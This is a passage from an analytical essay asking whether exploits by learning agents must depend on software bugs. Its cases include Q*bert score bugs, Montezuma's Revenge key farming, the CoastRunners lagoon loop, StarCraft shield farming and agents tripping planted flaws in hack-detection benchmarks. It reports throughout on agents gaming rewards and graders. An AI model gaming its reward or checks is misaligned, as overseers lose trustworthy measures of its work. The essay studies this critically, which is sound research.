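Nothing in the update refers to levels, lives or the game's code. The researchers also left room for odd strategies. They let each game continue after the agent lost a life, so that it could learn plans spanning several lives, and they allowed up to 25,000 joystick decisions per game (100,000 frames, or nearly 28 minutes at 60 frames a second).

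They trained three networks for each game, each for ten hours on 400 processors. Each network then played its game 30 times, with a random pause of up to 30 actions at the beginning of each play to vary the starts.

### Nearly a million points on the first pyramid

In its best games, the record-breaking network completed the first pyramid in a particular sequence, and the next pyramid did not appear. Instead, the cubes began to blink, the agent hopped apparently at random, and the score rose rapidly until time ran out. A million points in 28 minutes is about 600 a second, enough to pass the old record in 40 seconds. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, thought the agent could keep scoring indefinitely, so the final score mainly reflects the time limit.

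Someone who did this at home would not have seen a record score on the television, because the game's counter has five digits and returns to zero after 99,999. The software that totalled the agent's score presumably allowed for each rollover, but researchers can't assume that. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used package that combines an Atari emulator with a wrapper, mishandled the rollover in another game, Montezuma's Revenge. When the score passed a million and rolled over, the software recorded a loss of a million points. *First return, then explore* (2020) had to correct this before an agent could learn to score higher.

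The network could not repeat the trick reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that it got a low score in 22 of the 30 test games. Apparently the length of the opening pause decided whether the level ended at the right moment. The pause rarely mattered otherwise in this game. Nine of the 12 results from the group's own Q*bert experiments have a spread of zero, meaning the network got the same score in all 30 games.

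The bug's unreliability is useful evidence that it produced the high score. All 30 games used the same weights, game code and time limit, yet the score was about 99 per cent lower when the bug wasn't triggered. This comparison comes close to the strict test of dependence, which would be to replay the games on corrected code, though nobody has reported doing so.

### What the average conceals

The published result for this network is a mean of 263,242 ± 433,050 points. This mean combines two very different kinds of game, and probably no game ended near it.

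The two kinds can be separated with some arithmetic. Thirty games with that mean add up to 7,897,260 points. If the eight lucky games averaged 970,000, they account for 7,760,000 of the total, which leaves about 6,200 for each of the other 22. This is a calculation and not a reported result, and it is sensitive to the assumed figure, for which the paper gives only "close to 1 million":

| Assumed average of the 8 lucky games | Implied average of the other 22 |
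|---|---|
| 960,000 | 9,900 |
| 970,000 | 6,200 |
| 980,000 | 2,600 |

The lucky games can't have averaged more than about 987,000, or the others would have averaged below zero. If the published spread is a standard deviation, and scores barely varied within each group, the lucky games averaged about 969,000 and the others about 6,500. A slightly different formula for the standard deviation gives 981,000 and 2,100. So the typical score was probably a few thousand points.

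That is poor compared with other results in the same experiment. Another of the three networks averaged 16,673, with almost no variation. The OpenAI strategy, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues had reprogrammed for comparison, produced a network that scored 12,775 every time.

The bug may have affected the study's main comparison. Across 24 pairs of networks, the simple strategy did significantly better in nine and significantly worse in seven. For each game, the researchers ordered each strategy's three networks by mean score and paired those in the same position, so the record-breaking network was paired with the one that always scored 12,775. They counted this pair as a significant win for the simple strategy because its mean was higher. But their statistical test compares ranks, and if the estimates above are right, the record-breaking network scored lower than the other network in most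 of its games. The test would then have found a significant difference in favour of the other network, and correcting the count would give each strategy eight wins. Chrabaszcz and colleagues concluded only that the simple strategy was competitive, which is true with either count.

### Luring Coily off the edge

The evolution strategy found a second way to score without finishing the first pyramid. The agent waited until Coily was right next to it, then jumped off the edge. Coily followed and died, and the agent collected points for the kill and repeated the move.

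In the February 2018 version of their paper, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent lost a life with each jump, but that killing Coily earned enough points for a new one. The BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ repeated this explanation. In the conference version that July, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote instead that the strategy relied on a known bug and that, for some unknown reason, the game did not count the jump as a lost life. Lehman and colleagues gave the second explanation in 2020, but two of them were among the original researchers, so this is not independent confirmation.

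Atari players provide better evidence. The Atari Compendium, a reference site, lists a bug that lets a player jump off the top of the pyramid without losing a life if Coily is close behind. The site adds that a player can use this to roll over the score counter without leaving the first pyramid. In March 2018, a player called FujiSkunk described the same trick on AtariAge, a forum for owners of old Atari consoles, and said it worked every time. Players had known about it since at least May 2006, when somebody asked during a high-score competition on the forum whether there should be a rule against "the top-jumping bug", and Ze_ro (2006), in *HSC Season 4 Week 3 Qbert*, declared it off-limits.

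The July explanation is therefore very probably right. The earlier mistake is understandable, because a viewer who sees the character fall to its death and the game continue needs some explanation for the extra life.

The bug test gives opposite results for the two explanations. If the agent really had lost a life and earned it back, every rule would have been working as the programmer intended. Killing Coily earns points, points earn lives, and falling takes away a life. The programmer would have set the reward too high, but that is a deliberate rule with an unforeseen effect, like the farming bonus that rewards replanting the same seedlings. The test would not class the strategy as an exploit, and anyone who still rejected it would have found an exploit that needs no bug. But if the game fails to subtract a life when it should, the program breaks one of its most basic rules. The strategy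 relies on that bug, so the test classes it as an exploit.

The agent's movements and score are the same under both explanations, so a researcher has to know what happens to one number in the game's memory to apply the test correctly. Even then, correcting the count would end the cycle only if a kill does not earn enough points for a new life.

### Game, emulator or wrapper?

Strange behavior in an emulated Atari game can come from the game's code, the emulator or the wrapper. When the blinking cubes made the news, some players suspected the emulator. In a discussion that LS650 (2018) started on AtariAge, the player Atariboy thought faulty emulation was more likely than a program stumbling on something nobody had ever seen. In another discussion, started by mckafka99 (2018), a player tried to move after completing the level, couldn't, and also wondered about the emulator.

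This was a sensible first guess. An emulator also has an unusually clear specification, since it should do whatever the console does. People can find out whether the emulator is at fault by running the game on a real console, without guessing what any programmer intended.

Some players already suspected that the bug was in the game itself. One remembered seeing the blinking mode once on a real console. FujiSkunk had seen it often enough to be sure it was a bug in the game, but had never triggered it on purpose. It happened when FujiSkunk tugged at the joystick while the game was still adding up the end-of-level bonus, and Coily always seemed to be on the pyramid at the time. FujiSkunk usually died before taking advantage of it. Lehman and colleagues call the bug previously unknown, which is fair in that nobody had worked out how to trigger it, but players had already run into it.

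On 2 April 2018 a player called gsampson35 reported reproducing the bug on a console and posted a video. The player copied the agent's route around the pyramid, waited a split second when the level ended, and then moved. The character could move only on the bottom two rows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention the reproduction in the July version of their paper. Because the console used neither the emulator nor the wrapper, the fault is by far most likely to be in the game's own code.

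Two years later, in the discussion that LS650 had started, a player called ChildOfCv proposed a mechanism, based on how the game stores its data:

1. Coily moves according to a countdown. When it reaches 7 the program picks Coily's next cube, and when it reaches 0 the program puts Coily there.
2. At the end of a level, the program freezes Coily by setting the countdown to 32. If the program has already picked a cube, the countdown then passes 7 a second time and the program picks again, so Coily advances two rows instead of one.
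3. In the agent's game, Coily was one row above the bottom when the level ended. The double move put it in a seventh row, below a pyramid that has only six.
4. The program keeps a list of horizontal positions for drawing the objects in each row. The list has no place for a seventh row, so Coily's position goes into the next location in memory, which holds the timer for the end-of-level bonus.
5. The program keeps overwriting the timer, which therefore never reaches zero, and the next level never starts.

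The proposal fits what FujiSkunk had noticed about Coily. It also explains why Coily keeps making a noise after disappearing from the screen, since the program plays the sound when it picks a cube. But ChildOfCv called the proposal "just a theory", had not yet inspected the memory of a game in this state, and asked whether anyone could supply a recording of one. Nobody seems to have published a confirmation since. It should be easy to test by watching the timer's location in memory while the cubes blink.

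If the theory is right, the fault is a missing check on Coily's row, the error is a corrupted timer, and the failure is that the second level never starts. That would make it an unhandled case, since presumably nobody had thought about Coily being below the pyramid. However, applying the bug test doesn't require knowing the cause, because a game that never moves on after the player completes a level is plainly not doing what its programmers wanted. With the swimmers, people could disagree about whether the behavior was a bug even though the mechanism was well understood.

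The BBC asked Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, about the behaviour. Davis said it "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would do the same. He did not know the code of the Atari version, which was a port, a rewrite of the game for a different machine. His remark is therefore little help in finding the fault, and he had no special authority over what somebody else's program should do, but it shows how obvious the malfunction was to someone who knew the game.

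### The key that came back in Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers made the opposite mistake with Montezuma's Revenge, reporting a bug where there was none. The player explores a series of underground chambers, collecting keys and jewels. Rewards are so rare that an agent pressing buttons at random earns one about every half a million steps.

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (July 2018) described an agent that got round this problem using one recorded human game. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording. Once at least a fifth of its attempts matched the human's score from there, the researchers moved the starting point back a little, repeating this until the agent was playing the whole game. It scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

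At 4 minutes 25 seconds in the video of the agent's game, a key reappears and the agent uses it to take a route that the human had not taken. OpenAI first attributed this to "a flaw in the emulator" in its description of the released code, which survives in jperl's copy, *atari-reset*. By December the researchers had changed their minds. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) described the same moment as "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". The key comes back after enough time has passed. They were self-described novices and had recorded the demonstration themselves with a tool that let them rewind their mistakes, which may be why they had never come across the feature.

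Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, also call the returning key a feature. They point out that some levels require the first room's key more than once, so a player sometimes has to wait for it to return. This is a strong argument, because the designers are unlikely to have made levels that a player could finish only by relying on a bug.

The bug test would have classed the agent's route as an exploit in July and as legitimate play in December, although neither the agent nor the game had changed. The Q*bert jumps, by contrast, were first thought to show the game's rules working as intended and were later attributed to a bug. In both cases, competent researchers described the behaviour accurately but were wrong about what the program was doing or was supposed to do. These mistakes don't refute the test, but they weaken the idea that questions about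 code are easier to answer than questions about what people want.

Some faults in this game lie outside the original code. *First return, then explore* reports that in the Arcade Learning Environment's version, an agent on its last life could not go on to the next level, which does not happen in the original. This lowered the agent's score because it had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, so it often reached the end of a level on its last life. The researchers avoided the problem by ending each game at the first death.

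### What researchers did with the scores

Mhammedi and Cohan also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that did help the agent. In the middle room of each level, an agent that jumps left from a rope and touches the platform where a skull rolls loses a key and receives points for it. An agent could do this only once per key, but the key in the first room keeps coming back, so their search algorithm could fetch the key, make the jump and return for another indefinitely, without exploring any further. This loop depends on both the bug that awards the points and the feature that brings back the key.

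Mhammedi and Cohan in effect applied the bug test. They wrote a check that detected the room and the jump, treated any points earned that way as an exploit, and abandoned that branch of the search. But they accepted scores from agents that waited for the key. Some of their best agents went back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, collecting the same key repeatedly instead of travelling to distant rooms for others. Someone who doesn't know the code would find the two tricks about equally suspicious.

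Other researchers have also excluded scores that relied on a bug. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) describes an agent that occasionally scored more than 100,000 points through an unreported bug, with a maximum of 804,900, but leaves those games out of the average.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the Q*bert bug in the game. They listed the discovery of bugs among their paper's contributions, and their abstract describes agents that "learn to exploit the environment and perform much better". They had defined the agent's task as maximising its total reward solely by interacting with the game. The record-breaking network did what they asked under that definition, and it relied on a bug to do so. This counts against the claim that relying on a bug is enough to make a solution an exploit.

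The Q*bert case is not a decisive counterexample, because the researchers may have been following the usual practice of reporting whatever score the game gives. Reporting the score does not mean they accepted the blinking cubes as good play, and they never said whether they did. But even among people, a bug does not seem to disqualify a score automatically. The players in the 2006 competition all knew that the top-jumping trick was a bug, and one still had to ask whether it was allowed.

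## What it means to depend on a bug

The Q*bert network triggered the blinking-cubes bug in only eight of its 30 games, so games with the bug could be compared with games without it. Researchers rarely get such a comparison by chance. Usually they find a fault in a simulator and a solution that scores well there, and have to work out whether the solution depends on the fault.

A solution depends on a bug if fixing the bug would make the solution fail. The bug test concerns only this relation, although two others are easier to detect. A bug can be present without affecting the solution, and because nearly every large program contains bugs, presence alone is no evidence against a solution. A solution can also trigger a bug, meaning that the faulty code runs and produces an error, without needing the bug to succeed.

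Triggering a bug doesn't mean depending on it, because many errors have no effect on the result. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes propagation as a separate step between an error and a failure. If a racing simulator miscalculates the tyre temperature whenever a car reverses, but never uses that temperature, a driver can trigger the bug on every lap without gaining any time.

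Some recent benchmarks automatically detect when an AI agent triggers a bug. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tests agents on command-line tasks that contain planted flaws, and software flags any agent that triggers one. In an earlier version built on text games, one planted flaw was a hidden file of solutions. Opening the file raised the flag, even if the agent then ignored the solutions and solved the game unaided. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) acknowledges that an agent may open files out of curiosity, and that a weaker model may trigger a planted bug by accident. The flag therefore reliably shows that an agent triggered a bug, but it is only weak evidence that the agent depended on it.

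### The fall in score

Let π stand for a policy, which is whatever determines an agent's action in each situation, such as a trained network. Let J(π; E) be the average score that the policy earns in environment E. (It is an average because many games involve chance.) Take two versions of the environment that are identical except that somebody has corrected the fault in one of them. The policy's dependence on the fault is:

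J(π; faulty) − J(π; corrected)

The same policy appears in both terms, and only the code changes. Other definitions use J differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which two reward functions are "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the average score under one function and lower it under the other. This definition varies the policy and the reward but keeps the environment the same, so it can describe cheating without reference to a bug.

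Suppose an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a wall. It earns 100 points for arriving and loses one point per step. Walking round the wall takes 10 steps, but a fault in the collision code lets the agent slip through at one spot, which takes only 4. Training produces a policy that uses this gap. If a programmer then closes the gap without retraining the agent, the agent still goes to the same spot and pushes at the wall until the game ends after 50 steps.

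| Policy | Score in the faulty game | Score in the corrected game |
|---|---|---|
| Slips through the wall | 96 | −50 |
| Walks round the wall | 90 | 90 |

The slipping policy scores 96 with the bug and −50 without it, so it depends on the bug for 146 points. But if the researchers retrain the agent in the corrected game, it learns to walk round and scores 90, only 6 points less than before. The bug was worth those 6 points, which are the best possible score with the bug minus the best possible score without it.

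The bug test has to use the dependence of 146, because the test applies to individual solutions and the bug's worth is not a property of any one solution. An agent that walks round the wall in the faulty game has a dependence of 90 − 90 = 0, although the bug is still worth 6. A test based on worth would classify both agents the same way. It would also miss some exploits. If slipping through took 10 steps, the same as walking round, the bug would be worth nothing, yet a policy that used the gap would still drop from 90 to −50 after the repair. The bug's worth is more useful to an engineer who has many faults to fix and wants to know which inflate the scores most.

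Statisticians make a similar distinction. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much a prediction model relies on one of its inputs by scrambling that input and seeing how much the model's errors grow. They don't refit the model without the input, which is a separate procedure that can make the input look unimportant if other inputs carry the same information. They also point out that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs, as the two policies would if both routes took 10 steps. Their main measure is a ratio, which suits errors but not game scores, because scores can be negative and dividing 96 by −50 doesn't give a meaningful result.

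The exact size of the dependence doesn't mean much either. With a limit of 500 steps instead of 50, the same bug and policy would give a dependence of 596 points. The test's result depends on whether the solution still succeeds, and this one never reaches the goal.

A more adaptable agent is harder to judge. Suppose that in the corrected game it tries the gap, finds it closed, and walks around the wall, reaching the goal in 12 steps. Its score drops only from 96 to 88, so the policy's success doesn't depend on the bug. But in the faulty game the agent did go through the wall, and most researchers would reject that run. Philosophers who define causes by what would have happened otherwise have long had the same trouble with backup causes, since a stone that breaks a window is still the cause even if a second stone was about to break it anyway. One remedy is to judge the run instead of the policy,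 by replaying its four recorded moves in the corrected game, where they end at the wall. As agents get better at recovering from surprises, researchers will be able to tell less from a policy's overall score about how it reached that score.

A run is particularly easy to judge when the fault is in the scoring program, because the behaviour can stay the same. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robots' attempts at tasks, recommends scoring the same attempts twice, once with the program used in training and once with a panel of others that the policy never encountered.

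Faults can also hide one another. Suppose the collision code ignores any object marked as intangible, and both the wall and the agent are marked that way by mistake. Correcting either mark alone changes nothing, so the agent's dependence on each fault is zero. Correcting both lowers its score by 146 points. Researchers who suspect several faults therefore have to correct them together as well as separately.

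### An arm with a dead motor

In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to control a simulated arm, the OSCAR-6. A change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its target by swinging its elbow. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution took five times as long as it had before the change.

The bug was an obstacle, and a researcher who rejected the solution merely because the simulator had a bug would be making a mistake.

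Unfortunately, the formula might support that researcher. While the motor was dead, the network's commands to it had no effect, so the search could not weed out bad ones. If somebody repaired the motor and kept the same network, those commands might fling the arm past the target, which would lower the score and make the policy appear to depend on the bug. Nobody has reported trying this, but any solution that has adapted to a handicap may fail when the handicap disappears, even if it never needed the handicap to succeed.

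A fall in score therefore counts towards the bug test only if the fault let the solution do something that correct code would have prevented. The wall example meets this condition, since no policy can take an agent through a solid wall. The OSCAR-6 arm, by contrast, could probably have swung itself round even with a working motor, as long as the motor was idle and let the base turn freely.

A bug that gives an agent reward can still hold it back overall. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players craft tools from materials they gather. By selecting an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make the item appear without crafting it. The reward code counted this phantom item, but the agent couldn't use it. With only a phantom crafting table, the agent couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, and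 the researchers suspected that this was the main reason it never learned to. The agent's reward for the table depended entirely on the bug, but it would probably have learned to earn more without it.

### From dependence to exploit

The sufficiency claim goes straight from "this solution depends on a bug" to "this solution is an exploit". Written out in full, the argument needs more steps:

1. The solution's success depends on a fault.
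2. The task that people meant to set is the one the environment would pose if the fault were corrected.
3. So the solution would fail at the task they meant to set.
4. If a solution would fail at the task people meant to set, they would not accept it as doing the task.
5. So the solution is an exploit.

Steps 2 and 4 are extra premises, and neither is about code. They are easy to overlook because they hold in the most familiar cases. Feldt, for example, wanted programs that could brake an aircraft in a simulator with correct arithmetic, so a program that worked only when the force calculation overflowed was useless to him.

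The multiplexer rules that Babak Hodjat's team accepted are a useful comparison because they depended heavily on something that was not a fault. A multiplexer uses some of its inputs as an address to select which of the others to pass on. The system in the anecdote was EC-Star. In *Tackling the Boolean Multiplexer Function Using a Highly Distributed Genetic Programming System*, Shahrzad and Hodjat ran it on an 11-input multiplexer, in which three address bits select one of eight data bits.

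A simplified set of rules for that version shows how the order of evaluation can save space. Each rule lists some conditions and outputs 1 or 0. If the rules must work in any order, they can never contradict one another, and covering every case takes 16. Each of the eight data bits needs one rule that outputs 1 when the bit is selected and equals 1, and another that outputs 0 when it is selected and equals 0. But if the engine reads down the list and stops at the first rule that applies, nine are enough. Eight rules handle the cases where the answer is 1, and a final rule with no conditions outputs 0 for everything else. Someone who expected 16 rules would think that nine could not work.

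If the engine read the same list from the bottom, it would reach the rule with no conditions first and always output 0. A multiplexer should output 1 for exactly half of the 2,048 possible inputs, so the number of correct answers would fall from 2,048 to 1,024, which is no better than chance. These nine rules depend on the engine's order about as much as the slipping agent depends on the gap in the wall, but nobody would call them an exploit. Every program depends on features of the machine and software that run it, so dependence is suspicious only when the feature is a fault.

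EC-Star's compact rules are therefore not a counterexample to sufficiency, but a slightly different case might be. Suppose the engine's documentation had stated that the order of the rules never matters. Then the effect of order would be a bug, and the same rules would rely on it. A team that wanted a working multiplexer on that particular engine would presumably keep the rules, since they give the right answer for every input. A team that planned to move them to another engine would have to reject them. The code and the solution are the same for both teams, but the teams differ on premise 2, which is whether the team meant to set the task as it would be with the bug corrected.

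### An opponent that runs out of memory

In 1997 Miikkulainen taught a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a competition at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. According to Lehman and colleagues, most students entered programs that searched ahead for good moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network whose unusual move encoding let it choose very distant squares. It evolved to play such a square straight away, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and so forfeited.

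A program that stores every square needs ten billion entries to cover a board 100,000 squares wide and 100,000 high. If it stored only the occupied squares, the distant move would add one entry. The crash was therefore avoidable, and a program that can't handle a legal move fails to meet any reasonable specification for playing on an infinite board. The distant move would have wasted a turn against corrected opponents, so the quick wins depended on faults in the original opponents' code.

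One could still defend the network. Its move was legal, and the competition's rules treated a crash as a loss. Exploiting an opponent's mistakes is a large part of most games. A chess player who wins because the opponent overlooked an attack on the queen would not have won so easily if that mistake had been corrected, yet nobody calls the win cheating. But a player who won by making the opponent faint would not get much credit. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a bug, but they mention no objection from the organisers.

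Under the most literal version of the bug test, the network's behaviour would not count as an exploit, because the faults were in rival students' programs rather than in the simulator, the game or the grader. That seems arbitrary, since the same crash would have been a bug in the game if the organisers had supplied a built-in opponent, as StarCraft does.

A better answer depends on what the competition was for. If the students were supposed to write programs that could keep running whatever an opponent played on an infinite board, memory management was part of the challenge and the wins were fair. If they were supposed to compare strategies for getting five in a row, the task was meant to exclude crashes and the wins were exploits. Taking advantage of an opponent's poor judgement is nearly always fair, but making it crash is fair only if the ability to keep running is part of the contest.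 Premise 2 can also become false later, when players or designers adopt a bug as a feature.

### Right answers reached through a fault

Premise 4 is also weaker than it looks, because a bug can lead to a correct result. Suppose a program has to find a factor of a very large number and tries candidates from a random-number generator. A bug confines the generator to a narrow range, and a factor happens to lie in that range. Without the bug, the program might have run for centuries. Its success depends completely on the bug, but anyone can check the factor by division, and nobody would call the result an exploit.

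Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a similar case from real hardware. Thompson used evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish two electrical signals with different frequencies. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature. It also relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip, so the same configuration could not be relied on to work on other chips. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues discuss it alongside the multiplexer among their valid solutions. Whether the quirks were faults depends on what the manufacturer had promised, but in either case the circuit did distinguish the signals.

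In Feldt's experiment, the fault only produced a false report that an aircraft had stopped gently. With the factor, the fault helps to produce the result, and the evidence that the result is correct comes from elsewhere. This difference seems to be the main reason people reject the first result and accept the second.

But a solution can be good even if its score depends on a bug. Imagine a mathematics grader that is supposed to accept only decimals, but has a bug that makes it accept everything. An AI system answers "1/2", which is correct. A repaired grader would reject the answer for its format, so the score depends on the bug. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies the training of AI systems with automatic graders, divides accepted answers into correct ones and hacked ones, both of which earn the same reward. Under that division, "1/2" would be correct, whereas the bug test would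 class it as an exploit. Researchers who care about mathematics rather than formatting should keep the answer and repair the grader.

The sufficiency claim is therefore false, but a weaker version holds. A solution that depends on a bug is an exploit if the task was meant to exclude the help that the bug gave. To apply this version, a researcher has to know what the task was meant to exclude. This is so obvious for a braking simulator or a solid wall that finding the bug is almost enough to show that the solution is an exploit, but for a competition between students' programs, somebody has to ask the organisers.

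## Why looping boat racers escape the test

Even if relying on a bug isn't enough to make a solution an exploit, every exploit could still rely on one. The best-known case against this claim is the racing boat that circles for points.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

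The researchers included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games, and used the game's score as the reward. They assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, since a boat that follows the route passes the targets.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it averaged about 20 per cent more points than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

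A boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race, as in this invented example. Suppose the route has 50 targets worth 100 points each, so a boat that hits them all and finishes scores 5,000. A boat that circles in the lagoon and hits three targets every six seconds scores 50 points a second. It reaches 5,000 after 100 seconds and keeps scoring, while the boat that finished cannot add to its total. If finishing earned a 1,000-point bonus, the circling boat would need only 20 more seconds to catch up.

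The looping does not seem to rely on a malfunction. The targets come back, presumably so that later boats or laps have something to hit. The score goes up when a boat hits a target, and a damaged boat can carry on, as in many arcade games. OpenAI attributed the looping to where the targets were placed. Of the four grades of departure, it falls under a deliberate rule with an unforeseen effect.

Two later accounts differ from OpenAI's on where the game and its points came from. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, which seems to be a mistake. OpenAI's post never mentions Atari. According to the post, the researchers were using Universe, OpenAI's own software for training and measuring agents, and the screenshot shows a web game. The mistake doesn't affect the story, but it would lead anyone looking for a bug to search an emulator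 that was probably never involved.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. This suggests that the researchers added the points, but OpenAI says they were the game's own score. The game's designers probably chose them for people, who mostly want to win the race anyway. OpenAI's mistake was to treat the score as a measure of racing, which it could have done without writing any scoring code.

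Krakovna and colleagues also mention a condition under which shaping rewards are safe, which is that they are "potential-based". Such a reward pays for an improvement in some measure of the situation, and takes the payment back if the measure falls. If Φ(s) is the measure in situation s, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the reward for moving from s to s′ is:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the boat's distance along the course, a boat that circles gains and loses the same amount, for a total of zero. But CoastRunners awarded points for each target and never subtracted any.

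### Shields that grow back

Some agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge ran out of bounds to let the built-in player fight for them. The agents also found a way to earn points repeatedly. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) states that the goal is to win as many battles as possible. If time runs out, the learning agents lose.

The benchmark offers a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but by default it also rewards agents for damaging and killing enemies. The extra rewards are justified because learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard in most of the battles, according to *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

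Some enemies have shields, which absorb damage before it reaches their health. A shield grows back if the enemy isn't hit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare enemies they could have killed, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports the same behaviour with a different learning algorithm. Its agents controlled three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are stronger at close range. A good way to win is to shoot, retreat when the Zealots approach, and shoot again. After brief training, the agents won almost every battle. Then their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Dharna and colleagues say the benchmark's designers patched the exploit, but evidently the patch didn't remove it from every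 version.

The size of the reward can also reveal the behaviour. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight imitation of the benchmark, explains that the original scales its rewards so that the total should fall between 0 and 20, but agents can exceed 20 because enemies regenerate. A total above 20 therefore suggests that the agents have earned points for damaging the same shields more than once.

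Whether the reward code was sound depends on what it did when a shield recovered, for example if the agents removed a 50-point shield and then waited for it to grow back fully.

| Treatment of recovered points | Reward for one cycle |
|---|---|
| Subtract them | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| Ignore them | 50 |
| Count them as damage | 50 + 50 = 100 |

Subtracting the points an enemy recovers would make this part of the reward potential-based, and the agents would gain nothing by waiting. Ignoring those points is the natural way to implement "a reward for damage", and it fits Samvelyan's account. Counting recovery as damage would be a coding mistake, which a programmer could easily make by taking the absolute value of the change in an enemy's strength to keep the rewards positive. But if somebody corrected it so that the code ignored recovery, each cycle would still earn 50 points, so the agents would have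 triggered a bug they didn't need.

### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims wrote the score for his falling creatures as a direct measure of what he wanted, which was fast movement over land. The boat's points, by contrast, were part of a commercial game, and the StarCraft rewards were a training aid.

Lehman and colleagues report that Karl Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

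When a uniform tower topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half its height. A 10-metre tower therefore averages half a metre per second over ten seconds, and a tower twice as tall averages twice that speed. Evolution could raise the score just by making the creatures taller, even if they never walked.

Unlike Sims's swimmers, these creatures did not need inaccurate physics. A real tower would also fall over, and a more accurate simulator would give the creatures much the same score.

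### The argument against necessity

These cases support a short argument:

1. The people who set the task would not accept the solution as doing the task, so it is an exploit.
2. Every part of the code works as its authors meant it to.
3. So there are exploits that do not rely on a bug.

Someone could deny the first premise by saying that the agent simply played well. CoastRunners awards points, and the agent scored more than people did. A player in a high-score competition might well admire the lagoon trick and copy it.

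Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. They say that when researchers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, it doesn't matter whether the agent uses a loophole. From that point of view, specification gaming is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve its given objective. It becomes a problem when people also want the intended outcome.

Whether the boat's circling is an exploit depends on who set the task. It would be a fine result in a contest for points, but OpenAI wanted to measure how well agents race. The claim that an exploit must rely on a bug still fails if even one group of task-setters rejects a solution that runs on sound code. To defend the claim, one would have to deny that OpenAI had the right to reject the boat after choosing points as the reward, even though people often ask for the wrong thing and don't have to be satisfied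 when they get it.

The objection that the agents are simply playing well is much weaker for StarCraft. Samvelyan and colleagues had published the goal, and agents that farm shields for reward until time runs out lose the battle.

The second premise is less certain for the boat than people usually assume. OpenAI's explanation relies on the layout of the targets and doesn't mention anyone inspecting the game's code. If the targets came back sooner than the programmer intended, the high score might depend on a bug. There is no evidence that they did, but it can't be ruled out.

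Sims's falling creatures are a better counterexample than the more famous boat. Correcting the physics would not remove their advantage, and Sims clearly rejected them, since he changed the experiment to stop them. So on the narrow definition of a bug, the claim that an exploit must rely on a bug is false.

### Calling the objective a bug

A defender of the test could reply that the objective itself was the bug, because OpenAI wanted boats to finish the race but rewarded them for hitting targets. As with specification faults, counting any departure from what somebody wanted as a bug makes the necessity claim true by definition. The StarCraft benchmark shows why the resulting test is circular.

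In another of its battles, called "corridor", six Zealots face 24 weaker but faster Zerglings. The benchmark's designers expected the Zealots to win by blocking a narrow passage. The algorithm that farmed shields found a different strategy. One or two Zealots drew most of the enemies to the far side of the map and died there. The other Zealots hid in a corner, defeated the few enemies that came, and then attacked the remaining Zerglings from behind.

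Both strategies surprised people, and the agents learned both from the same kind of reward for damage, kills and victory. Everyone was happy with the ambush because it won the battle. If a badly chosen objective counts as a bug, this reward seems to have been sound in the corridor and faulty with the Stalkers, but judging that requires first deciding which behaviour to accept.

One version of this reply avoids the circularity. Samvelyan and colleagues had written down the real goal, so anyone can compare the reward with it before training starts. By that standard the reward is "faulty" in every battle, because it gives credit for things other than winning. One can then check which solutions still succeed under a reward for winning alone. The ambush still succeeds, but farming shields until time runs out does not.

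This gives the right answers, but only because scoring a solution by the real goal is the same as checking whether it does the task, so looking for a bug no longer adds anything.

### Keeping the test as a warning sign

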